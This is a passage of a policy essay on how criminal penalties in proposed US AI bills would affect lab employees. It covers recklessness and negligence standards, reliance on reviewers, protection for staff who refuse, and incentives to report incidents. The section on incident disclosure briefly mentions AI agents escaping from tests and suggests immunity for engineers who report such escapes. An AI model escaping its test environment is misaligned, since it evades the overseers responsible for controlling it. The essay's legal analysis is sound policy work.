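Requiring knowledge is fair to staff, but it gives them a reason not to read incident reports. A recklessness standard has a less obvious drawback. It requires awareness of a risk, which is easiest to prove against employees who have written about that risk. An engineer who has warned in public that AI may kill everyone has given prosecutors evidence of awareness that they may not have against a less thoughtful colleague.

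Legislators could limit this effect by tying recklessness to a particular fact, such as a known fault in a test environment, rather than to general beliefs about AI. A negligence standard would avoid the problem, because it depends on what a careful person would have noticed, but 20 years in prison is a very severe punishment for failing to notice something.

Strict liability suits companies better than individuals. A company can insure itself, raise prices or abandon a project, and it cannot go to prison. If an engineer is liable no matter how careful she is, she can do little to protect herself except quit.

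### What an instruction should change

Legislators could write the Nuremberg rule into the bills, so that a manager's instruction is never a defense but may reduce the punishment. This would change little, since American courts already treat employees in roughly this way, but it would warn staff who assume that whoever assigned the work is responsible for it.

A conditional defense would matter more where the law is unclear. Suppose the company's reviewers tell an engineer that a model does not "greatly" accelerate research, and she reasonably believes them. If they measured the speedup wrongly, she has made a mistake of fact and is probably not reckless. If they measured it correctly but misunderstood what the law means by "greatly," she has made a mistake of law, which courts are much less willing to excuse. In that second case, she is like a sailor who sinks an empty fishing boat because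 his captain says it is a lawful target.

A defense of reasonable reliance would protect her but not the reviewers or the manager. It should not apply if the violation was obvious, such as a training run over the limit during a pause, or if she knew that the reviewers had not done the test. Companies could abuse the defense by hiring compliant reviewers, so legislators could limit it to reliance on the regulator's own decisions, which American law already protects to some extent. This limit would leave staff exposed to liability whenever the regulator had not yet ruled.

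### Protection for people who refuse

A bill with criminal penalties would give many employees a stronger right to refuse, even if it did not mention retaliation. For example, an engineer in Austin who refused to continue a banned training run could rely on the Texas rule that protects employees who refuse to commit crimes. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not give her this protection, because it makes developers pay for catastrophes without making the training itself illegal.

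The Texas rule still doesn't protect an employee who refuses work she wrongly believes is illegal. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, she could face prison for working on a model with a prohibited trait, but she could also be fired for refusing to work on a model that turned out not to have it. A law that threatens staff with prison should protect any refusal based on a reasonable belief that the work is illegal, and let staff ask the regulator for a quick answer on whether it is.

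### Silence about incidents and the loss of safety staff

Much of what the public knows about AI agents escaping from tests comes from the companies themselves. Sanders and Casar relied on such disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when they announced their bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). If engineers could go to prison over an escape, some would stop writing down their doubts or would consult a lawyer before telling a colleague. They could also refuse to answer investigators, because the US Constitution gives individuals, but not companies, a right not to incriminate themselves.

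Tsetis expects the opposite, since he found that personal liability made him want to hear about problems early. Both effects are plausible. Executives who can be punished for violations they did not know about have a reason to look for them, while engineers who can be punished only for violations they knew about have a reason to avoid looking and to keep quiet about anything they do find.

Legislators could protect people who quickly report an AI system's escape and punish those who conceal one. American aviation regulators already waive penalties for many pilots who report an accidental, noncriminal violation within ten days. An AI law could give similar immunity to an engineer who promptly reports an escape she did not cause on purpose.

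The people most worried about AI may also be the first to leave if the work exposes them to prosecution, and less cautious people may replace them. The employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill evidently do not find this objection decisive, but a handful of supporters are weak evidence of what other employees think. If Congress wants a project to stop, losing its staff is part of the intended effect. The objection is much stronger for people who test models. According to Schlangen, the bill would forbid anyone even to possess a system with a prohibited trait, and a tester who discovers that a model can automate AI research is working with such a system. She would need an exemption that lasts long enough for her to report the finding and help remove the ability.
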